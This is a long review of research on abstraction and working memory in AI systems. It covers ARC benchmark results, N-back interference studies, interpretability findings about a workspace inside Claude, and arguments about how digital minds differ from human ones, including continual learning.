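| Number of different training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of words | 50 | 0% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always play the same part | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the experiment in the last row, each word was always an A or always a B during training, and the networks scored almost perfectly on new problems that kept this pattern. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers swapped the As and Bs, because they had learned which words were As rather than the rule. Two networks can therefore get the same score even though only one has learned the rule.

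The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention developed the same variables, though it needed about 40,000 training steps where the transformer needed 20,000. This fits Konidaris's view that a limited learner arrives at abstraction when there are too many cases to memorise. It also means that networks can learn to abstract without the restrictions built by hand into the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. But the small networks reproduced only the stage in which words become variables. They applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B, and Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages would require more varied rules.

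### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Researchers can ask larger models working on harder puzzles to state the rule they used, as Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did with grid puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Earlier, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) grouped simple puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and found that people did far better than the programs of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that a large gap remained with GPT-4, especially when it was given the puzzles as images.

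Newer models closed the gap for text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 of these puzzles, both as pictures and as tables of digits in which each digit stands for a colour. The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule, and they could write and run programs. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind:

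| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 did slightly better on the puzzles when given them as text than people did when given them as pictures. But about 27 percent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but it relied on the arbitrary numbering of colours and gave the wrong grid.

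With images, the models often stated the right rule but then failed to produce the correct grid. They had trouble even with the grid's size. Judging the models only by their answers would therefore underrate their grasp of the concepts in images and overrate it in text.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. The researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave with correct answers, and they had no human rules for wrong answers. People never saw the puzzles as digits, and might have used similar shortcuts if they had. A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer, although the rule and the answer agreed in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked.

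Beger and colleagues found clearer evidence that models depend on the format of the puzzles when they replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as "?" and "@". The rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. They suspect that the model had adapted to the usual digits by training on ARC puzzles. But it still solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles with symbols it had probably seldom or never seen used in them, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its success.

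*On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026), Mitchell's review of two such case studies, argues that evaluators should look beyond accuracy. Her group's next test applied this to newer models. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who has understood a rule can do more with it than complete one grid. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each rule in five ways:

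- write a program that carries it out;
- judge which of five new examples follow it;
- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backward from a final grid to a possible starting grid.

On 400 public ARC puzzles, the three models named above completed 84 to 89 percent of the grids. They passed all five of the other tests on 21 to 58 percent of those puzzles, but on only 1 to 8 percent of 50 new ones. Models also often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly.

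These figures are low partly because of the scoring. A model that passed each test 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33 percent of the time. The researchers also mostly used settings that limit how long a model reasons, and they did not test ordinary participants on the new puzzles, so it is unclear by how much people would have outperformed the models. The contradictions are harder to explain by these limitations, because a solver that has a rule and relies on it should not break it.

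*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models apply a rule, using 1,600 new puzzles built around the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle had three examples and ten grids to complete. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63 percent of the grids correctly. It got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in 23 percent. If each grid had been a separate 63 percent chance, it would have got all ten right in only about 1 percent of the puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as they would be if it had found the exact rule in some and a partial rule in others. It did best on puzzles about the centre of the grid (83 percent) and worst on counting (33 percent) and "same and different" (36 percent).

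Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the puzzles. They checked how often two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar representations than two that used different operations. The figure rose to 73 percent in the middle layers, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model grouped puzzles by what the solver has to do, even when the scenes differed a great deal. It grouped them less by the 16 concepts that people had chosen as categories. The researchers have not yet altered these representations to see whether the answers change, so the model may not use them.

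### How people solve the same kind of puzzle

People don't always find the rule or apply it correctly, so a fair comparison measures models against how people actually perform. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes how 260 people attempted 75 ARC puzzles, with up to three tries at each. Supervised participants solved 90 percent on average, and online participants solved 80 percent. The online scores ranged from 14 to 100 percent, even though the researchers had excluded people who solved ten puzzles or fewer. On the hardest puzzle, only 12 percent of online participants succeeded on the first try.

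People made systematic mistakes too. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people gave the right answer, but more gave one of three particular wrong answers. Many had seen the same plausible but mistaken rule in the examples. People therefore find unintended rules as models do, though they seem to do so less often and with different material. When Beger and colleagues compared the rules behind correct answers in ConceptARC, people more often wrote about objects and shapes, and models about cells, rows and numbers.

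Different factors also seem to make puzzles hard for people and for models. For people, difficulty rose with the complexity of the rule and had no clear relation to grid size or the number of colours. For models, difficulty depends heavily on whether the puzzle is presented as text or as an image, and to some extent on which symbols stand for the colours. However, Ahn and colleagues did not vary the format, and people might well struggle with tables of digits.

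As people practiced on the puzzles during the session, they started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They evidently began with most of the concepts they needed, as Chollet intended when he designed ARC.

### The record on ARC

Developers' systems, by contrast, have improved greatly. The best entry in a 2024 contest on the original ARC scored about 54 percent. It used a language model further trained on many altered copies of puzzles, with its weights adjusted again during the test. Soon afterwards, a preview version of o3 scored 76 percent on its low-effort setting and 88 percent on its high-effort one. People averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set.

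Chollet and his colleagues responded with harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent on it in May 2025, and the company's later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive environments, where the player has to discover the rules and goals by acting. The best score among leading models was 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

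On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same test with a different harness, the program that passes information between a model and a test. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what is in the model's context window.

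The 37-point difference suggests that Astra could discover nearly all the rules when it had the right information in view, and that many of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already seen or done. Managing memory well can therefore greatly improve how well a system handles new tasks, which supports the view that reasoning needs a well-managed temporary store for information.

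The two scores do not show that memory is the core of the ability. Astra still had to work out the rules, and we cannot tell from the scores how a model that was worse at this would have done with the same features. Nor do they show that Astra needed more room, because managing a context can involve deciding which past events matter and summarising the rest, which is a form of abstraction. They also do not show whether Astra has a limit like the three to five items that people can hold.

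### Acquired abstraction or other routes to a high score

This record could mean that AI systems have acquired abstraction, or that their scores have risen by other routes, such as training on similar puzzles, longer reasoning, programs and better harnesses. There is good evidence for each reading. Beger and colleagues note reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on public ARC puzzles, and the drop when symbols replaced digits is what one would expect from such training. But familiarity with a format cannot explain how Llama3-70B completes patterns of random words, or why disabling a particular set of attention heads destroys that ability.

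The readings also conflict less than they appear to. In Li and Webb's experiments, more training on more varied problems produced the abstraction, so a model that has practised on many puzzles may still have learned general rules. Longer reasoning may also give a model more chances to find and test such rules. The best-supported conclusion is that current systems abstract, but less reliably than their scores on a single format suggest, and partly in terms that people would not choose. None of this evidence points to a system that handles unfamiliar tasks without abstraction.

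Machines and people differ most clearly in how much experience and computation they need. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens. A person who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 150 million, less than a two-thousandth as many. In Li and Webb's experiments, the swap between A and B worked every time only after the network had trained on about 100,000 different examples, whereas infants noticed a pattern after hearing 16 strings three times each. However, the infants already had months of other experience and an evolved brain, while the networks started with neither.

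Mondorf and colleagues measured the effect of extra examples directly by training a small network, with about 18 million parameters, on their 1,600 puzzles. It completed 18 percent of the test grids with three examples of each rule and 77 percent with 24, which was more than any of the much larger language models had completed with three. People in Ahn and colleagues' study had two to six examples of each rule.

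Computation is harder to compare. In the *PotARCin* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 could write up to 120,000 tokens of reasoning, while half of the online participants' attempts at ARC puzzles began within 25 seconds. Nobody knows how to convert a person's 25 seconds of thought into tokens. But Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by prior knowledge and experience, so a model that matches a person's score after far more training is less intelligent than the person, even if both have found the same rule.

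## Whether AI systems have working-memory limits

Many language models do worse as they have more items to keep track of, and they make some of the same mistakes as people, even though a transformer seems to have an easier job. A person solving a grid puzzle has to keep a possible rule in mind while checking it against the examples, whereas a transformer has everything in its context window. If the window loses nothing, the model must go wrong in finding an item there or in using it afterwards.

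### The N-back task

Much of the evidence comes from an N-back task simpler than the one in the training studies. People see a single stream of letters, and a letter is a match if it repeats the one *N* places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of *b, k, d, k* is a match, but the last letter of *b, k, d, b* is not, because the other *b* was three places back. Psychologists call this kind of near miss a lure. People often mistake lures for matches, which suggests that they remember the letter but have lost track of its position.

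In an early study, Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang gave the task to GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that it had a working-memory capacity of about three, much like a person. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were not doing the task at all. They had each model name the letter it was using for the comparison, which shows how often it picked the right one:

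| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The weakest models named the previous letter almost every time, regardless of the instructions. A psychologist who saw a person do this would conclude that the person had misunderstood the task, and would not treat the score as a measure of memory. Models in the middle group tended to start correctly and then drift toward an easier task. When Hu and Lewis filled the early part of one such model's record with 1-back answers, the model became more likely to keep giving them.

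Llama 3.1 70B understood the task but still got worse as *N* grew. At 10-back it named the right letter 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent when it first saw worked examples of every easier version. These figures rule out a fixed limit of three for language models in general. They don't explain the decline, since the letter ten places back is as available in the context window as the letter one place back.

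### Finding an item and using it

The decline has two main explanations. In 2024, Gong and Zhang suggested in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that the attention calculation itself was responsible. If a model can't sharply separate the target letter from its neighbours, some of its attention goes to the neighbours and it reads the wrong letter. The other explanation is that attention reaches the right letter, but traces of other letters in the model's internal activity disrupt the decision.

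Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that models represent several items in an overlapping form, and that suppressing some of this content improved performance. However, imprecise attention could also produce errors that favour nearby items. Gong tested the two explanations against each other in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026), using the trials that models got wrong.

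Gong tested 15 models from three families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters, including four lures. The prompt contained three solved sequences and showed the correct answer to every earlier letter, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers. Gong also checked whether models were doing the task with the wrong *N*. This happened in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or higher.

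Performance was measured by sensitivity (*d′*), the distance between a model's typical responses to matches and to non-matches, divided by their spread. A model that cannot tell the two apart scores zero. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.91 at *N* = 4 and 0.52 at *N* = 6. If matches and non-matches were equally common and the model set its threshold midway between its typical responses to each, accuracy would fall from about 90 percent at *N* = 1 to about 60 percent at *N* = 6. The largest model's sensitivity fell from 4.28 to 1.15. Lures caused many of the errors. At *N* = 2, the median model mistook 79 percent of lures one place from the target for matches, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

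To find where these errors arise, Gong identified the attention heads that matter most to the task and recorded what they attended to. When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended more to a neighbouring letter in only 16 percent of misses at *N* = 2, 7 percent at *N* = 3 and 8 percent at *N* = 4. In roughly half of the misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In about another third, their output favoured the right answer, but the model lost it in later layers.

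Lures gave a different result. When a lure fooled a model, a neighbouring position received more attention than the target in over 90 percent of cases. Gong explains that these heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on such trials the copy is at the lure. The model then has to use the distance between the current letter and its copy to answer correctly. The model's internal activity contained information that distinguished lures from matches, but its answers made little use of it. A simple classifier that read this activity could tell the two apart almost perfectly at *N* = 2, and it correctly labelled 95 percent of the lures that had fooled the model.

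Gong then altered the models' internal activity while they did the task. In the most important of these experiments, he halved the part of the activity that encodes letter identity for every earlier item except the target. He repeated each change across models and values of *N* from 2 to 4:

| Change to the model | Median effect on *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
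| Halve the letter information of competing items | +0.60 |
| Remove an equally large random part of the activity | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

Halving the competing information helped in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model's sensitivity at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its unaided score at 2-back. False alarms fell by half or more, while the share of true matches it detected barely changed.

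This is good evidence that competing items cause many of the errors, but weaker evidence that the models' attention is accurate. By blurring every letter except the right one, Gong also gave the model a strong hint about which letter to attend to, which would help even a model with imprecise attention. It is also unsurprising that sharpening failed to help with lures, since a head already attending to the lure would only attend to it more strongly. The evidence against imprecise attention therefore comes mostly from the missed matches. The model could equally be selecting lures because it ignores position. Either way, the errors count as interference in the broad sense, because the model still has the information but confuses one item with another.

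The transformer design does not itself impose this limit. When Gong trained small transformers on N-back alone, a stripped-down one-layer model got worse as *N* grew, but two-layer models that learned their own code for position had a high sensitivity of at least 6.4 at every *N* from 1 to 6. The first layer can copy the letter from *N* places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters without involving the other letters. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer could learn the task perfectly. The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, enough for this method, but don't reliably use it. A plausible reason is that finding an earlier mention of the same word often helps predict ordinary text, while counting back exactly three words seldom does.

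All of Gong's models are small by current standards, and some are old. He warns that his account of particular heads may not hold above 14 billion parameters, because the work was already spread over more heads in the larger models he tested. But removing competing information helped the larger models more, so there was no sign within this range that interference affects larger models less.

### Old values and new ones

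Few everyday tasks resemble n-back, but many involve keeping track of changing information. A hospital record may list a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a nurse who asks for the current reading wants only the last. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested AI systems on a similar task. They gave each of 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform", a new value up to 400 times in shuffled order, then asked for the latest value in each. Most wrong answers were values that had since been replaced.

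Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Longer inputs are harder in other ways, so Wang and Sun also kept the length constant and varied the number of competing values. Accuracy still fell as that number increased. A model's number of parameters predicted how well it resisted interference, but the size of its context window did not. Explicitly marking the old values as outdated barely helped.

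Wang and Sun contrast this with people, whose recall usually stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, and who benefit from being told to disregard earlier material. The comparison helps describe how recall declines, but it doesn't show that people have better memory. A person could not keep 46 current values in mind without notes, and many of the models recalled all 46 correctly when there were few updates.

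Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models sequences of values from different categories and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. When each category appeared three times, the models averaged about 94 percent on both questions. At 300 appearances, they averaged 25 percent on first values and 3 percent on latest values. Overall, every model did worse on the latest values. In comparable experiments with people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse.

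Models' scores on the two questions had a correlation of only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, though a large working memory would presumably help with both. Parameter count accounted for about half of the variation in scores for first values and almost none for latest values. Wang and Sun had found a stronger link for latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the link was weaker in their own sample because it included many models that use only some of their parameters at a time. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained for long reasoning, had the highest score on first values but ranked 35th on latest values. The imbalance is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly as well on the latest values as on the first.

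The distribution of scores suggests that limited capacity does not fully explain these failures. With 200 or more appearances, scores for latest values tended to be above 85 percent in some runs and below 5 percent in others, with few in between. A store that was slightly too small would probably lose some of the 46 values each time. Results that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong look more like the result of processing the list in one of two ways, one of which returns old values throughout.

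In both studies, the amount of text a model can consult is a poor guide to how much it can use. To test whether a system can follow a long case file, an evaluator should therefore vary both the file's length and the number of similar, conflicting facts in it.

### How many items, and why

If similar items compete in language models as they do in people, the models might also have a limit of about four items. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs of names and tasks a model could keep apart in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They gave the model a list of pairs followed by some distracting text, then asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which accuracy fell halfway from its level with a single pair to chance.

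Models in the Pythia family with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters had capacities of 3 to 6 pairs. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, capacity rose from 3 pairs in the smallest model to 10 in the next and 24, the test's ceiling, in the third, then fell to 16 in the largest. Model size therefore made almost no difference in Pythia but helped in Qwen2.5, perhaps because their developers trained them differently. The figures also depend on the procedure. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 in this experiment and 38 in a second one with a finer scale. These results give no reason to treat four as a special limit.

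Vision models have shown a similar weakness. Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, asked models to find an object in a crowded picture. The models could do this when the object had a unique colour. When only its combination of features was unique, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they did worse as the number of objects grew. People also find this second search harder, but they can look at the objects one by one. The models seemed to detect the colours and shapes without reliably tracking which belonged together.

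These findings fit the account by Frankland and colleagues, in which a mind confuses similar items because it represents them with the same reusable codes. That account predicts that errors will be mix-ups and that these will increase with the number of competing items. It also explains why a small transformer trained only on N-back does not show the limit, since it has no other task to share its codes with.

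But other explanations predict the same things. The small network may do better simply because it has practised the task, while the pretrained models have mostly learned to look for matching words. Interference also occurs in any system that compares similar items imprecisely, whether or not the similarity helps it to generalise. To support the trade-off in particular, researchers would have to show that the features which help a model generalise are the ones that cause the confusion, and none of these studies measured both in the same network. (Frankland and Webb are also among the co-authors of the vision study, so it is not independent of the group that proposed the account.)

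Xiong and colleagues report that models with better working memory also score higher on standard benchmarks. Larger models may be better at both, so this correlation isn't evidence against the trade-off, just as the similar correlation in people isn't.

Researchers could test the trade-off between generalisation and accuracy by training networks of the same size on N-back together with varying numbers of other tasks that use the same letters. The trade-off would have strong support if the networks that generalised best to new tasks also made the most errors on lures, and if giving them separate codes for N-back reduced both the errors and the generalisation. Existing results from AI systems are consistent with the trade-off but are not strong evidence for it.

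### A workspace inside Claude

The N-back experiments involve information that the model has to retrieve from earlier text. A model also has to keep track of unwritten conclusions that it reaches while computing a single token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes how Claude models do this.

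They looked for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find the pattern for "spider", for example, they calculated how small changes in activity would affect the probability of that word, and averaged the result over a thousand pieces of text. They could then check which patterns were active at any moment, even when the model was about to say something else.

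Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" is active partway through the calculation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 similar questions. The researchers also suppressed the ten most active patterns at each point, excluding those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, the model could barely answer such two-step questions, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find an answer in a passage.

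The researchers compare this set of patterns to the global workspace in theories of the human mind. About 25 patterns were active at a typical point in the text. They accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and the model writes fluently mostly through activity outside these patterns.

Twenty-five active patterns represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one word can activate patterns for several related words. After Claude read the word "shark", for example, the active patterns included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To get a better estimate, the researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked after each word which words on the list were active. When the words were unrelated, about six of those it had already read were active, and this number stayed the same as the list went on. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly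 the whole list was active within a few words, including animals Claude had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category rather than recalling its members, which resembles a chunk in that one idea brings many words with it.

The figure of six and the human figure of three to five measure different things. The six includes any word that was active in at least one of the model's middle layers, though only one or two were active at a single layer. It also covers only what was active while Claude read, which may be less than Claude could keep active if a task required it. Words that drop out remain in the context window, where attention can retrieve them.

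Better evidence of a limit comes from asking Claude to do two things at once. It could hold two concepts in its workspace while copying an unrelated sentence, but it had difficulty with a multi-step sum while keeping another concept active. People have similar difficulty, and in both cases it seems to depend on how demanding the tasks are as well as how many items they involve.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the comparison with a human workspace. Signals in the brain loop back and can sustain a thought for as long as a person attends to it, whereas signals in a transformer pass through the layers once for each token. It is also unclear whether ideas in a transformer compete for a place as sharply as they seem to in people. The method can find only concepts that have a single-token name, and it cannot show how they fit together. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight"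 doesn't show what has eight legs. This omission is important because binding concepts together is a large part of what working memory does in people. The company that makes the models also did the research, which covers only a few of them.

Even so, the finding helps to explain how a model can store an enormous amount but use only a little of it at once. Halford and colleagues distinguished how much a person can store from how much they can relate in one step. The two are hard to separate in people, because the same few items are involved in both. In a transformer, separate parts handle them. The context window stores information, and the workspace holds what the model is using at the moment, so a longer window doesn't necessarily enlarge the workspace.

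### Writing as a substitute for memory

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers saw 21 become active first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. A calculation with enough steps would need more layers than the model has. Hu and Lewis describe this kind of failure when a model is asked who was married to the performer of "Imagine". Early layers identify John Lennon, but the remaining layers often fail to get from him to Yoko Ono.

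If the model writes "John Lennon" first, it can use all its layers for the second step. The Anthropic researchers found direct evidence that written steps partly replace the workspace. When they suppressed the most active patterns, Claude's scores on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it had to answer immediately.

Writing can also make N-back easier. A model doing 3-back could write down the last three letters after each new one, so that the letter it needed was always first in the newest group and it no longer had to count back through the sequence. But the old groups would stay in the context window and add interference, because each would look much like the current one. Wang and Sun's models returned outdated values in this situation, and o1's poor rank for latest values shows that long reasoning does not reliably prevent such errors.

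Notes outside the window can avoid this if the system replaces old entries instead of adding new ones. In Wang and Sun's hardest condition, the model has to find 46 current values among 18,400 pairs. A program that stored one value per category and overwrote it at each update would end with only those 46. Replacing old entries in this way may account for some of the gains when GPT-4 used programs for letter puzzles and when GPT-6 Astra had help managing its context on ARC-AGI-3. The system still has to decide what to record, and its notes will lack any detail it wrongly judged irrelevant.

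Like the bracket-matching machine that marks its row, a model with a narrow workspace could consider many things together by working through a few at a time and writing down the results, but this would take many more steps.

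## What differences in architecture would mean for advanced AI

Solving a problem in many thousands of small written steps may be practical for a computer but not for a person, who thinks more slowly and has less time. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits like these explain much of what is distinctive about human thought. People have short lives in which to gather data, each has only one brain to think with, and they cannot copy its contents to another. An AI system without one of these limits has less need for the abilities that help people cope with it.

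### Three limits on human thought

People have to learn from limited data. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would probably be killed before seeing them all. Griffiths therefore expects people to have strong inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that leads a learner to one conclusion rather than another. He compares evolution to an earlier round of training that supplied many of these biases. Our short lives may also explain childhood, because new information is more useful to someone with many years left to use it. It therefore makes sense to explore when young and rely on what one knows later.

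AI developers can overcome this limit by collecting more data, as they did for GPT-3. But it still applies wherever data are scarce, as in cosmology, or when an assistant has to adapt to a new user within a few conversations.

People break problems into parts because a single brain has limited computing power. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little pattern, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The whole method fits in a short booklet. Griffiths concludes that subgoals result from limited computation and are not necessary for intelligence, because a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal.

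This is true in principle, but the computing power required grows very quickly. With ten options at each move, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moves. A planner that knows a good halfway position can search for two sequences of ten moves instead, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁰ possibilities, or five billion times fewer. Without a halfway position, a computer a billion times as powerful can look only nine moves further ahead. Advanced AI systems will therefore probably still use subgoals on long problems, though they may need fewer than people do.

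Limited communication explains teaching, language and writing, which let people pass on some of what they know. Machines can transfer data directly, so Griffiths expects some of them might do without these abilities. Although developers can copy language models exactly, the models learned from text that people wrote to get around their own limits. They may therefore have picked up human subgoals and concepts, including some they do not need.

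Griffiths points out that all vertebrates share the three limits, so his argument can help explain how people differ from machines, but not why people reason better than chimpanzees.

### Speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages he expected digital minds to have. The list, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, begins with speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A task the brain finishes in under a second can therefore take little more than a hundred operations in a row, so the brain has to do many at once.

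The ratio of ten million between those speeds is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, since a large language model needs billions of calculations for each token. A model that wrote 75 words a second would be 30 times as fast as a person who speaks 150 words a minute. Much smaller differences would still matter. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) notes that a mind only 10 percent faster than another would gain more than an extra month of thought every year.

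Adding processors helps less than one might expect. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of the work, the whole task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If processors can share 90 percent of a task, a thousand of them finish it only about ten times as fast as one, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Much of written reasoning is sequential, because a model must finish one step before it can work out the next step that depends on it. Extra processors could follow several lines of reasoning at once, which Sotala thinks might provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent". However, separate lines of reasoning amount to a larger workspace only if the system can combine their contents.

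### Copying and sharing

A person usually takes two or three decades to become productive, whereas a digital mind can be copied as soon as there is hardware to run the copy. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program combining their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. Sotala imagined skills as modules that one mind could master and pass to all the others. Both forecasts depend on the minds storing knowledge in compatible forms.

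Copying a trained model is now routine, but methods for sharing what the copies learn are less advanced. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys systems that save memories and reusable skills outside the model, where other copies can read them. Researchers can also merge the weights of separately trained models. Saved notes are easier to share than changes to the weights, but they may contain less of what the first copy learned, just as reading a surgeon's notes does not give someone the surgeon's skill. Identical copies also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may be worse at catching one another's errors than a smaller group of people with different experience.

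### Recall and the size of the workspace

A language model can consult the exact wording of everything in its context window, while people forget exact wording soon after they read it. This should be a large advantage in work that depends on details, such as comparing a contract with a hundred earlier ones. But models can still return an outdated value from a long list when the right value is also in the window.

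Bostrom also expected digital minds to have larger working memories, which might let them "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can only calculate laboriously. He warned against comparing human working memory directly with the size of a computer's memory. The same warning applies to context windows, because the workspace researchers found in Claude kept only about six unrelated words active as it read. The larger working memory Bostrom described is therefore still mostly a forecast.

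### Learning after training

The greatest disadvantage of current AI systems is that they learn little that lasts once training ends, whereas a person who starts a new job gets better at it over months. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but new learning tends to damage old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model learning its *k*th task should keep its total error across all *k* tasks, *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ, low, but it may have data only for the last one. The tasks share weights, so a change that reduces error on the new task can increase it on the old ones. Common remedies are to mix in old examples, to penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on, or to give each task some weights of its own.

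Hou and colleagues describe mixed results on how much models forget when they are trained on new material. In one set of experiments on models with one to seven billion parameters, larger models forgot more. In another, training on new tasks also weakened the models' safety training, which is a reason for caution about systems that keep learning after their developers have tested them. But some of what models appear to forget can be recovered, and a 10-billion-parameter model learned new text with hardly any forgetting when its training included a little of the old text. Models also tend to forget less when they train on their own attempts at a task than when they train on answers from elsewhere.

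Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems improve with experience. In one of their six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels (*vrf*, for instance, marks a verified purchase). It scores higher the fewer queries it needs, so it should do better as it learns the labels. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of that knowledge wrong. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

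gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. The highest gain was 25.4 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The same model gained 18.2 percent when it kept notes. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6 percent and cost the most. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback, or relied too heavily on the latest cases.

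The maximum may be unattainable on some of the tasks, and newer models may do better. But the most successful method was to keep everything in the context window, which works only until the window is full.

Google's sleep framework is meant to help a model retain what it learns. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model holds new information in fast, short-term components while in use. During a "sleep" phase, it takes no input and moves this information into previously dormant weights so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then generates examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on the best of them. In Google's tests, a model that learned several unfamiliar languages in sequence lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary training caused forgetting. These are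 the company's own results, and its mathematics test used a model with only eight billion parameters.

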